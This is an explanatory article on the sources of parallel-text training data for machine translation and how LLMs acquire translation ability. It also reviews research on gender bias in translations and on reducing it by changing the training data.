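# Bias, copyright and consent in the parallel-text training data of machine translation systems

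## What is parallel text, and where does it come from?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Systems built only for this job learn it from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences in one language, each matched with its translation in another. For example, Tiedemann and Luo's *OpenSubtitles2024 Bilingual Benchmark* (2026), a set of film and television subtitles, pairs the English "Where are you going?" with the Finnish "Minne olet menossa?" This pair comes from a test set, but training pairs look the same.

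During training, a translation model takes the English sentence as input and has to produce the Finnish one piece by piece. Before each piece it gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Early on it might put 5% on *minne* as the first word and 30% on *missä*. Both mean "where", but *minne* asks where to and *missä* asks where at. The training program checks which word the human translator used, then adjusts the model's internal numbers a little so that *minne* would have got a higher probability. It does the same for *olet*, given that *minne* came before, and so on to the question mark. In symbols, for a source sentence $x$ whose translation $y$ has $T$ pieces, training pushes down the quantity

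$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

over millions of pairs. Researchers call this supervised learning, because every input comes with an answer that somebody has already given.

The model infers that a verb of going takes *minne*, or learns something equivalent, from thousands of pairs where the two appear together. It also learns the translators' other choices. The English "you" doesn't specify number or formality, but *olet* addresses one person informally. A translator who pictured a group, or a stranger owed some politeness, would have written *olette*. The subtitler chose *olet*, presumably after watching the scene, and the model learns that choice without the scene.

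### From documents to sentence pairs

Translators mostly deliver whole documents, so someone has to match up the individual sentences, a step called sentence alignment. Williams and Haddow (2021), in *The ELITR ECA Corpus*, did this for reports of the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and publishes in 23 languages. They downloaded the PDFs, extracted the text, split it into sentences and machine-translated every document into each of the other languages. A program called Bleualign then compared, for example, the machine's rough French with the official French report and matched sentences that shared enough word sequences. It measured the overlap in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that is also a standard measure of translation quality, and a score of at least 10 counted as a match. This produced 41.9 million sentence pairs across 506 translation directions. The model that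 made the rough translations had been trained on 364 million older pairs. Subtitles are easier to align because they carry timestamps, and lines that appear at the same moment in two files for the same film usually match.

Web mining finds matching sentences without knowing which documents are translations of each other. A neural network turns each sentence in a web crawl into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists whatever their language. A program then pairs each sentence with the closest one in another language. The method behind CCMatrix, one of the largest mined corpora, accepts a pair only if the two sentences are clearly closer to each other than to their other near neighbors. A fair number of the resulting pairs are still wrong.

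Back-translation creates sentence pairs where few exist. To build an English-to-Finnish system, a developer takes ordinary Finnish text, machine-translates it into English, and trains the system on the resulting pairs. The English may be clumsy, but people wrote the Finnish, which is what the system has to learn to produce.

Filtering then removes pairs that look bad, such as duplicates, pairs with a sentence in the wrong language, and pairs where one side is far longer than the other (Williams and Haddow used a cutoff of nine to one). Newer filters use quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation without comparing it to a reference translation.

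### Who translated it, and for whom

Parliaments and public bodies supplied the early parallel text. Canada's parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansard, in English and French, and around 1990 IBM researchers used them to build the first statistical translation systems. The Europarl corpus later collected the debates of the European Parliament, and EU law, UN documents and the European Medicines Agency's texts followed. These institutions translate because people are entitled to a text in a language they can read. The translations are careful, but they use formal language that few people speak at home.

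Religious communities translate scripture into languages that hardly any publisher serves, so the Bible and the Quran often appear in corpora for low-resource languages (languages with little digital text available for training). JW300, a corpus drawn from the publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, also supplied text in such languages until its owner refused permission.

Volunteers also produce a great deal of parallel text. Some translate the menus of free software into their own language, and others translate articles for Global Voices, an international citizen news site. The largest group by far writes or uploads subtitles. Tiedemann and Luo (2026), in *OpenSubtitles2024*, count 7.7 million subtitle files in 92 languages and regional variants. All of them come from the user-run site OpenSubtitles.org, and the collection is twice as large as the previous edition.

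Translated web pages come from many kinds of site. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked which sites the translated pages in an English–French crawl came from. Based on the fifty largest sources, about 35% came from academic sites, mainly from doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Dictionaries and travel sites such as Airbnb contributed about 15% each, and professional material such as Microsoft's technical documentation another 8%.

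The translation industry holds parallel text of its own in translation memories, databases that store past translations segment by segment so that translators and agencies can reuse them. When a sentence from last year's manual reappears in this year's, the software offers the old translation. Language service providers, the agencies that act as intermediaries between clients and translators, have accumulated these memories for decades. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, observes that a translation memory already has the form that supervised learning needs, with source text as input and target text as desired output. Some large agencies train their own translation engines on these memories, and agencies may also sell the data to third parties. Ownership of the memories is contested, but in practice translation data "tends to accrue in large organisations", as Moorkens,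 Way and Lankford (2025) write in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this data exists.

The public stock is easier to count, because most of it passes through one place. OPUS is a free online collection that Jörg Tiedemann, now at the University of Helsinki, has built up with colleagues since 2004. Its maintainers gather corpora from many sources, align every language pair they can, and hand the results out in common formats. Tiedemann, Aulamo and colleagues (2023), in *Democratizing neural machine translation with OPUS-MT*, describe two of these: plain text for people who train models, and translation memory files for people who translate. In November 2026 the OPUS front page gave a total of 102.9 billion sentence pairs in 1,038 languages. That figure needs some care, since a sentence that exists in 24 languages counts once for every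 pairing of them. A few of the corpora, with the front page's sizes:

| Corpus | Sentence pairs | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | 27.2 billion | Film and TV subtitles from volunteers |
| NLLB | 22.7 billion | Sentences mined from the web, after a method from Meta's No Language Left Behind project |
| CCMatrix | 17.1 billion | Sentences mined from web crawls |
| ParaCrawl | 4.6 billion | Pages of multilingual websites |
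| GNOME | 1.7 billion | Menus and messages of free software |
| DGT | 1.4 billion | Translation memories of the European Commission's translators |
| UNPC | 543.9 million | United Nations documents |
| Europarl | 217.4 million | European Parliament debates |
| bible-uedin | 88.3 million | Bible translations |
| GlobalVoices | 14 million | News articles from volunteer translators |

OpenSubtitles and the eight largest corpora of crawled web pages make up more than four-fifths of the collection. Europarl, which a generation of researchers used to learn machine translation, makes up 0.2%.

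Almost nobody who produced these translations did so to train a machine. Williams and Haddow note that human translation is expensive, so developers reuse text translated for other purposes. One exception is TICO-19, a set of texts about Covid-19 that professionals translated to help developers of translation systems. It accounts for about one sentence pair in 100,000 in OPUS.

This raises three main issues. Bias is a systematic skew in a system's translations toward some groups of people, languages or viewpoints, which the system picks up from skewed text. The copyright issue is whether the law lets a developer copy translations and train on them without permission from the rights holders, who may include both the original author and the translator. The consent issue is whether the translators, and the communities whose languages these are, agreed to this use of their work, whatever the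 law requires.

### What large language models changed

Dedicated translation systems usually need parallel text for each language pair, but a large language model (LLM) can translate after training mainly on unpaired text by predicting the next word. According to Stap's *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025), an LLM develops this ability through incidental exposure to multilingual and parallel text. Moorkens and colleagues likewise hold that an LLM does not need much parallel data for the particular pair it translates, provided its training data includes text in both languages and some parallel data somewhere. If so, whether disputes about parallel corpora fade will depend on how much translated text the supposedly unpaired data contains and how much that text contributes to the LLM's ability to translate.

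In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens (words or word fragments) used to train Google's model PaLM. They found that 1.4% of the natural-language training examples were bilingual, and they extracted more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages. Dedicated translation systems trained on these pairs performed about as well as systems trained on the same amount of standard research data.

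Shao and colleagues then tested the effect of such text by training twelve models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of web documents that mix two languages. Removing those documents lowered the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contain actual translations, about 0.3% of the training text, raised it to 20.2, while putting back only those that switch between languages without translating raised it to 12.4. The timing of parallel data also matters. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib and colleagues (2025) gave a model its parallel data at the start of training, and the model lost its ability to translate from English to Chinese once that data ran out.

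Other researchers think the ability comes mostly from elsewhere. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe that LLMs can still translate after developers exclude sentence-level bilingual text. The most developed version of this view is the interlingua hypothesis of Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*. They propose that an LLM converts the source sentence into internal features that belong to no particular language, then generates the target sentence from those features with much the same machinery it uses for ordinary text. If so, skill in each language separately should predict how well a model translates between them. It largely does for Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), where one score per source language and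 one per target language explained 93% of the variation in BLEU.

The most informative experiment used Xhosa, a South African language that is scarce in the training data. Researchers gave one copy of Llama extra training on paired Xhosa and English sentences, and another copy the same amount of unpaired text, four-fifths of it Xhosa. The BLEU score for Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with the pairs and to 24.81 with the unpaired text. With a smaller model, TinyAya, unpaired text produced 73% of the gain that pairs did.

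That is strong evidence about what a finished model needs in order to improve, but much weaker evidence about how it learned to translate. Brinton and colleagues state that parallel data may be necessary during the original training, so the Xhosa result and the removal experiment do not really conflict. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) report a consistent result in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four English–Finnish models with 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% parallel data and found that the internal representations of the two languages lined up about equally well in all four. However, they did not measure translation quality, and their "0%" model may have seen some parallel text, because it trained on FineWeb, the same family of web text in which Shao and colleagues found stray translations. Shao and colleagues also found that without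 bilingual documents, sentence-level meaning still lined up across languages but the matching of individual words broke down. For example, "The students should receive a grant immediately" was translated into German without "immediately".

The most likely interpretation is that models form a shared space of meanings without translations, but need a small number of them to translate accurately. The models in these training experiments have one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact proportions may not hold for the largest systems.

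Only a small amount of parallel text is worth adding deliberately to a finished LLM. In *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lin, Martins and Schütze (2025) fine-tuned BLOOM-7B1, an open multilingual model with seven billion parameters, on OPUS sentences that pair English with Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese or Chinese. Its average score on a set of translation, question-answering and classification tests rose from 52.8 to 53.8 with 1,000 pairs, 54.0 with 10,000 and 53.9 with 50,000. Quality mattered more than quantity, since 10,000 unfiltered pairs raised the score to only 53.2. Translation out of English improved a little, from 69.1 to 70.3, and translation into English did not improve.

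For comparison, Tiedemann and colleagues consider a million pairs a good base for a dedicated system. An LLM developer can apparently get by with 10,000, though Lin and colleagues chose languages that BLOOM already covered well, and BLOOM's web-scale training data may have included translations.

Developers who want more parallel text than people have produced now generate it with machine translation. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, start from the premise that human-translated corpora are too small for pretraining, the long first phase in which an LLM learns from raw text. They used English web pages with machine translations into French or Swahili, about 150 billion tokens per language. Joining each page to its translation for the first 100 billion tokens of training, then shuffling the pages separately for the last 20 billion,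 gave an English–French BLEU score of 34.03, compared with 19.25 for shuffling throughout. For Swahili the scores were 13.18 and 9.07. When the pages were joined throughout, the Swahili score was still better than with shuffling, at 12.28, but the French score swung from checkpoint to checkpoint, sometimes above the score for shuffling and sometimes below it, and once dropped to 0.24.

*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a trillion tokens across 36 languages. The systems that produce such text learned to translate at least partly from human translations, so a subtitler's choice of *olet* over *olette* can reach a language model whose developers never downloaded a subtitle.

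## Does unequal gender representation in the corpora bias translations?

English often doesn't specify a person's gender where the target language requires it. "The doctor" becomes *el doctor* or *la doctora* in Spanish, and "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French for a male speaker and *je suis heureuse* for a female one. Translation systems mostly produce the masculine form, often even when a "she" or "her" in the sentence shows that it is wrong. Researchers call this the masculine default. The usual explanation is that systems reproduce an imbalance in their training corpora, which contain far more masculine forms than feminine ones.

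The corpora contain more masculine than feminine forms, though how many more depends heavily on the counting method. The evidence that translation systems simply reproduce this imbalance is weaker.

### How lopsided the corpora are

The gender representation ratio of a corpus is the number of words referring to men divided by the number referring to women. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, calculated it for four Spanish–English corpora from OPUS: Europarl, Global Voices, the web-crawled CCAligned, and WMT-News, a small set of news translations from the Conference on Machine Translation. They drew two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each corpus.

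Counting is awkward in Spanish because every noun has a gender, including *la mesa* (the table) and *el coche* (the car). The researchers therefore gave each Spanish sentence to an LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, along with five worked examples. The LLM had to list every noun and pronoun, decide whether each one referred to a person, and give its grammatical gender. In *El presidente está en la reunión* ("The president is in the meeting"), *presidente* counts as a masculine person word, and *reunión* drops out because a meeting isn't a person. On 100 Europarl sentences that the researchers had labeled by hand, the LLM's F-score was about 90%. (An F-score combines the share of the right words that it found with the share of its answers that were right.)

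In the first Europarl sample the LLM found 541 masculine person words and 136 feminine ones, so the ratio is

$$\frac{541}{136} \approx 3.98$$

or about four to one. Leaving out objects makes a big difference here. Across all nouns and pronouns the same sample has 3,531 masculine and 3,131 feminine words, a ratio of only 1.1. The other samples came out as follows, with the English side of the same sentence pairs for comparison:

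| Corpus | Spanish, masculine words per feminine word (two samples) | English, male words per female word (two samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 3.98 and 3.94 | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| CCAligned | 4.03 and 4.54 | 1.07 and 1.07 |
| Global Voices | 4.48 and 4.39 | 1.43 and 1.43 |
| WMT-News | 6.04 and 5.22 | 3.08 and 3.44 |

Since both columns cover the same sentence pairs, the gap between them must come from the counting, the grammar or the translators.

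Much of the difference between the English and Spanish figures comes from how the words were counted. For English, Derner and colleagues used a fixed list of nine male words (such as "he", "man" and "boys") and nine female ones, so "the president", "my colleague" and "the teachers" were not counted. The first Europarl sample has 55 listed words in English and 677 person words in Spanish. In CCAligned, the English counts are so low (16 male, 15 female) that a ratio of 1.07 reflects a difference of one word. Derner and colleagues present the English figures only as background.

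Spanish grammar adds to the gap. A mixed group of teachers is traditionally *los profesores*, a masculine plural, and the method counts it as masculine. Derner and colleagues argue that this is justified because guidelines now recommend naming both groups, as in *profesores y profesoras*. That is a fair argument if the ratio is meant to measure how visible women are in a text, but counting this way makes it a poor guide to how many men the text is about. What the writer meant hardly matters for a translation system, because the system learns from the word forms in the text.

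Another quirk of the method instead lowers the ratio of masculine to feminine words. *Persona* (person) and *víctima* (victim) are feminine whoever they refer to. Across all eight samples, words with a fixed gender like these make up 258 of the 1,078 feminine person words but only 92 of the 4,964 masculine ones. Leaving them out would raise the overall ratio from 4.6 to 5.9.

Earlier researchers counted Europarl's speakers instead of its words. *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016) includes a database of 3,586 members of the European Parliament, 26% of them women. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, used the database to label the speaker of each sentence for 20 language pairs. Men spoke 67% of the sentences in the 1.4 million English–French pairs, and the share was nearly the same in the other language pairs they checked. Europarl's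 male-to-female ratio is therefore about two to one when counting sentences by speaker, four to one by Spanish person words, and 1.4 to one by the English word list.

Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, found a much smaller skew across 55 languages. Their program also counts words from a list. To build the list, native speakers translated about thirty English nouns for people and relatives, such as "man", "mother" and "person", into each language and sorted them into masculine, feminine and unspecified. The program divides the number of matches in each class by the total number of words.

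Muller and colleagues report results for two test sets and a sample of raw web text, none of which is a parallel training corpus, though they describe some of their material as training data. Averaged over the languages, masculine nouns were 1.1 to 1.2 times as common as feminine nouns in all three sources. Masculine nouns made up 0.144% of words and feminine nouns 0.128% in FLORES, a test set of about 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia and related sites. The figures were 0.224% and 0.180% in NTREX, a test set of about 2,000 news sentences, and 0.260% and 0.212% in 100,000 web documents per language from Common Crawl.

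Some texts have more feminine nouns than masculine ones. The English side of FLORES has almost twice as many, and Lithuanian leans masculine in the news set but feminine in the web data. Only 16 of 54 languages leaned masculine in all three datasets.

Such a short list misses most of what Derner and colleagues counted, since it has no pronouns or professions, and it finds a match in only about one text in ten. It can also match the wrong sense of a word, as with Vietnamese *ba*, which means both "father" and "three". So the small ratio doesn't refute the large one. The pipeline also showed that some of the masculine default is already in the human translations. An English headline in NTREX reports that a shark injured a 13-year-old, without giving the child's gender, but the Spanish translator wrote *un niño* and the Catalan translator wrote *un nen*, both meaning "a boy".

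### From a frequent form to a default

Suppose a system has to translate "The doctor arrived" into Spanish, and that in its training corpus human translators wrote *el doctor* in 80% of comparable sentences and *la doctora* in the other 20%. (These numbers are only for illustration, and real translators would often write *médico*.) The English gives no clue which is right. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to *el*, the average training penalty on these sentences is

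$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. A well-trained model therefore gives *el* 80% and *la* 20%, an accurate copy of the corpus.

The distortion arises during translation, when the system normally looks for the most probable output. That is *el* every time, and because *doctora* is very unlikely after *el*, *doctor* follows. An imbalance of 80 to 20 in the corpus therefore becomes 100 to 0 in the translations. Vanmassenhove and colleagues similarly explain that a system without information about a speaker's gender picks the statistically most likely form. They add that most systems of the time translated each sentence in isolation, so a name in the previous sentence did not help. In one of their examples, a woman says that she is happy and the system writes *je suis heureux*. When they put a label with the speaker's gender before the English sentence, the system wrote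 *heureuse*.

In "The doctor finished her shift", the word "her" suggests that the doctor is a woman. But masculine translations of "the doctor" outnumber those with *la* four to one, so "her" has to shift the odds by more than a factor of four for the model to choose *la*. It may not, because "her" in a training sentence often refers to somebody other than the doctor, and the model has to learn to tell these cases apart. For a mechanic, where perhaps one translation in a hundred is feminine, "her" has to shift the odds by more than a factor of 99. This would explain why systems go wrong most often with women in jobs that people associate with men.

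### How often systems get it wrong

In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer published WinoMT, the test on which most later ones build. It has 3,888 English sentences in which only a pronoun reveals the gender of a person with a job. One example is "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful," where a correct Italian translation must make the housekeeper male. The sentences contain equal numbers of men and women. In separate subsets, people have either the gender that US labor statistics would suggest for their job or the opposite one. A program finds the word for the job in the translation and checks its gender. According to Kappl's *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), all the systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested showed significant bias.

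Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, tested three dedicated translation models on WinoMT from English to Italian, and Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, did the same with three LLMs. Both studies also checked whether a model translated a sentence correctly with both "he" and "she". A model that always translates "librarian" as feminine is right half the time without using the pronoun, but it gets no credit under this stricter measure.

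| Model | Men correct | Women correct | Right with both "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (dedicated) | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (dedicated) | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART (dedicated) | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 (LLM) | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase (Llama 2 after more training, partly on parallel text) | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct (TowerBase after instruction tuning for translation) | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

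OPUS-MT, which was trained on the OPUS collection, got the gender wrong in 79% of its translations about women, and in 91% when the woman had a job that people associate with men. The scoring program counts a translation as wrong if it can't detect a gender, which happened with 9% to 13% of the LLMs' translations. The true error rates are therefore somewhat lower, but there are too few undetected cases to explain why Llama 2's error rates for men and women differ by more than 50 percentage points.

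The 2026 study also replaced the pronouns with "they", which gives no clue to the person's gender. Among the translations with a detectable gender, Llama 2 and TowerBase used the masculine form about 85% of the time and TowerInstruct 75%.

Kappl built a German version of the test, WinoMTDE, with 288 sentences. German nouns show gender themselves, so a system only has to preserve that gender in translation. Google Translate still turned *die Managerin*, a female manager, into the Spanish *el gerente*, a male one. Error rates for the six systems tested ranged from 4% of sentences (GPT-4o-mini into Spanish) to 63% (SYSTRAN, a partly rule-based system, into Russian). Google Translate got a third of the Spanish sentences wrong. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate overall and had the smallest average gap between men and women, but it still got 45% of the Russian sentences wrong. Kappl notes that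 the scoring program struggled to match German words with their translations, so some of the errors counted are scoring mistakes.

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are gender-neutral. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* by Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), 15 systems translated Basque sentences about people's jobs into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. Every system favored masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and NLLB-200.

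Murillo and colleagues then compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country to see whether the systems at least reflected who does which job. The share of feminine translations tracked the share of women in each occupation only moderately. For Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.49 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.19. Housekeepers were the most extreme case. Women make up 96.5% of them, yet the bias score corresponds to masculine forms about 24 times as often as that share would predict. Nurses were the only occupation that several systems made feminine slightly too often.

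In the Basque test and the test with "they", no single masculine translation is a mistake. *El médico* is the conventional Spanish for a doctor of unstated gender, and a human translator might well write the same. The bias is visible only across many translations, where almost none of the housekeepers are women. In WinoMT and WinoMTDE, however, the source states the gender, so a translation that contradicts it is an error.

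The most recent general-purpose models in these tests date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and the older systems suggests that newer models may well do better when the source contains a clue to a person's gender. It's less clear that they would stop using the default gender when the source contains no clue.

### Do the outputs mirror the data?

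The evidence that word frequencies matter is fairly direct. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, tested the rival explanation that a model might avoid feminine forms because they are longer to produce, whatever their frequency. Translation models break uncommon words into pieces, and feminine forms tend to take more pieces than masculine ones. For instance, *doctora* may need two pieces where *doctor* needs one.

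To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often the masculine and feminine forms of 40 professions occur in OPUS-100, a sample of OPUS with about a million sentence pairs per language. They then measured how accurately OPUS-MT produced each form in German, Spanish and Hebrew on WinoMT. The system was more accurate on forms that were frequent in the corpus, and rare forms were split into more pieces. After the researchers accounted for frequency, the number of pieces had no detectable relation to accuracy in any of the three languages. With only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, they could have missed a small effect.

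Eluz and colleagues also trained the model further on equal numbers of "he is the" and "she is the" sentences, each naming a profession, and its choice of gender became more accurate. Adding the profession words to its vocabulary as whole pieces brought little further improvement for German and made the bias worse on some measures for Hebrew and Spanish. These results suggest that word frequency causes the bias and that the splitting of profession words is a by-product of frequency.

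Derner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with LLMs that write stories instead of translating. They briefly fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 invented sentences that were either all about men, all about women or half and half. Before this training, one of the models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, used 3.4 masculine person words for every feminine one in its Spanish stories. That ratio rose to 3.9 after training on the sentences about men, and fell to 2.1 with the balanced sentences and 1.1 with those about women. The output moved in the expected direction but came nowhere near the ratios in the training sentences, which were around 100 to 1 for those about men and 1 to 100 for those about women, since a few thousand sentences can't outweigh everything a model learned before.

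If models mirrored their data closely, they would prefer whichever form of a word, masculine or feminine, is more common in the corpus. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) checked this word by word in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French or Italian. They chose models trained only on MuST-C, a public dataset, so that they could count every form. They looked at words that describe the speaker. For example, "I have become a student" requires *diventato* in Italian if a man says it and *diventata* if a woman does.

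On average, the masculine form accounted for 68% to 71% of the occurrences of these words in the training data. But when the main model produced a feminine form, it was usually the rarer form of that word (in 173 of 197 cases in Spanish, 130 of 152 in French and 140 of 152 in Italian), so the model was clearly not just choosing each word's more common gender.

That result is weaker evidence about text translation than it seems, because these systems process the speaker's voice. A system that uses a woman's voice as a clue will often produce the rarer form. A second measurement by Conti and colleagues is more relevant. They blanked out the audio, so the part of the model that writes the translation could use only the preceding words. The main model then gave the masculine form an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than its share of the data. For *diventato* the preference was 85%, although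 the masculine form makes up only 57% of that pair in the corpus. The model seems to have learned a general preference for the masculine and applied it even to words where the corpus is nearly balanced.

Masking the parts of the audio that mattered most to the choice of gender showed the same default. It flipped 52% to 67% of the feminine forms, depending on the language, but only 19% to 25% of the masculine ones, so the feminine forms depended far more on evidence in the audio.

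Conti and colleagues see this as a challenge to the assumption that bias just reflects the data. Their finding can still be consistent with Eluz and colleagues' results, because a model can favor masculine forms in general and also do better with words that were common in its training data. The studies also used different material, since one tested professions in text and the other mostly tested words like "become" and "grown" in speech.

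### How much the corpora explain

None of these researchers estimates what percentage of the bias comes from the corpus, but some comparisons hold the corpus roughly fixed while the bias changes. Conti and colleagues trained their main model and a second set of models only on MuST-C. The main model handled several target languages, while the others had a different design and one target language each. The main model got the gender right for 77% to 81% of female speakers, and the others for 39% to 50%. None of the models had gender-balanced data, so the difference must lie in how well each learned to use the speaker's voice.

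The Tower models showed a similar pattern. The extra pretraining that turned Llama 2 into TowerBase included parallel text, and it left both the masculine default and the accuracy on women almost unchanged. Instruction tuning then raised accuracy on women from 23% to 52% and lowered accuracy on men by about five points. At least 29 points of TowerBase's 77% error rate on women were therefore not an inevitable result of its pretraining text. Manna and colleagues can't say which part of the tuning helped, but the tuning examples may have been less skewed.

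Gender imbalance in the corpora explains much less of the bias when the source states the person's gender than when it doesn't. Without a stated gender, the model relies mostly on the imbalance in its training text, and because it picks the most likely form, it uses the more common gender almost every time. When the English says "she", however, human translators generally used the feminine, so the corpus contains the right answer. A model that had fully learned to connect the pronoun with the job would translate these sentences correctly even if its corpus had four men for every woman. The imbalance makes that connection harder to learn, because the corpus has few examples of female mechanics and training rewards the model for guessing *el*. But a system that translates the German *die Managerin* ("the female manager") as the masculine Spanish *el gerente* is less accurate than the translations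 it was trained on.

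## Can changing the training data reduce gender bias?

Iluz and colleagues made a translation system choose genders more accurately by training it on a balanced set of sentences about professions. Developers have tried adding copies of sentences with the gender swapped, training further on a small balanced set, labeling sentences with a person's gender, and replacing gendered translations with neutral ones. All four methods can raise gender accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but the scores overstate how broadly some of the gains apply. The quality filters that developers run over training data may also undo part of the gains.

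### Swapping the gender

To swap a sentence pair, a developer copies one that mentions a man, changes the man to a woman in the copy, and trains on both. In English this often means changing one pronoun, but in French more words may have to change. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary, 2023) gives the example of *Le soldat allemand est très content* ("The German soldier is very happy"), which becomes *La soldate allemande est très contente*, with four of the six words changed.

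An early attempt avoided this problem by using machine translation to produce the new translations. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, swapped words like "he" and "she" in English training sentences, translated the results with their own system, and trained it further on the old and new pairs together. On the WinoMT test, where a system that always chose the masculine would score about 50%, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% for German and from 49.6% to 52.8% for Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% for Hebrew. Naik and colleagues, who also got poor results from machine-translated swaps, suggest that the translating system has the same bias that the new data is meant to remove.

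Naik and colleagues therefore edited the existing translations. Their program finds the word for the profession, works out which other words must agree with it, and looks up or generates the new forms. They fine-tuned three systems on only 413 balanced sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 77.2% for Spanish, from 53.5% to 70.6% for French and from 41.2% to 57.3% for Italian. BLEU fell by no more than 0.3 points on any of their test sets.

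Some of the swapped pairs were wrong, however. In the pair for "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing," the program changed "he" to "she" and *le client* to *la cliente*, but left the French pronoun as *il* ("he"). From pairs like this, the French system learned to translate "she" as *il*, and it made the same mistake in ordinary news text. The Spanish and Italian systems didn't, probably because those languages usually leave out subject pronouns.

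WinoMT misses the error because it checks the gender of only one job title in each sentence. Given "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car," one fine-tuned system wrote *La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture*. This passes because the driver is correctly a woman, but the translation also makes the hairdresser a woman, which the English doesn't support, and changes "she" to "he". Naik and colleagues often saw both people take the pronoun's gender, in all three languages. They suspect that the systems learned to react to any pronoun in the sentence instead of working out whom it refers to. If so, part of the gain in accuracy comes from this shortcut.

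### Training on a small balanced set

Saunders and Byrne had more success when they wrote the balanced data by hand. They put 194 professions into the sentence "The [profession] finished [his/her] work" and translated the 388 results. One English-German pair is "The engineer finished her work" and *Die Ingenieurin beendete ihre Arbeit*. Further training on these sentences took minutes on one graphics processor.

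| System | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 |
| Original and machine-translated swapped pairs | 64.0% | 42.5 | 52.8% | 27.7 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 68.6% | 26.7 |
| 388 sentences, trained until progress stopped | 85.3% | 36.5 | 72.4% | 25.3 |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty on forgetting | 74.2% | 42.2 | 67.8% | 27.2 |
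| First system's translation, with genders corrected by the fourth | 81.7% | 42.5 | 68.4% | 27.7 |

When Saunders and Byrne removed all of WinoMT's professions from the training sentences, German accuracy still reached 71.2%, so the gain doesn't come only from new vocabulary.

The loss in BLEU comes from what researchers call catastrophic forgetting: a system that trains on hundreds of nearly identical sentences gets worse at everything else. One remedy adds a penalty to the training objective $L$:

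$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{B})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{B}$ is the value of a parameter before the extra training, $F_j$ estimates how much that parameter matters for general translation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters that matter a lot close to their original values.

The last row of the table uses a second remedy. The original system translates the sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with different gender endings, and the retrained system picks one. Most of the wording stays the same, so almost no quality is lost. The method also works on other companies' output. It raised Google Translate's German accuracy, as recorded in 2019, from 59.4% to 80.0% without access to Google's model. Naik and colleagues found that a simpler remedy is to mix a few hundred ordinary sentence pairs into the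 388. That recovered most of the lost BLEU for Spanish and Italian, but only about half on some French tests.

Real sentences worked much less well. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, took English–Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies and discarded roughly 20,000 about men, leaving 54,000 pairs split equally by gender. They used these to fine-tune a system trained on two million Europarl pairs. BLEU improved from 26.9 to 27.5, but gender accuracy rose only from 46.6% to 48.3%. The best variant, which combined the biographies with all of Europarl, reached 49.8%.

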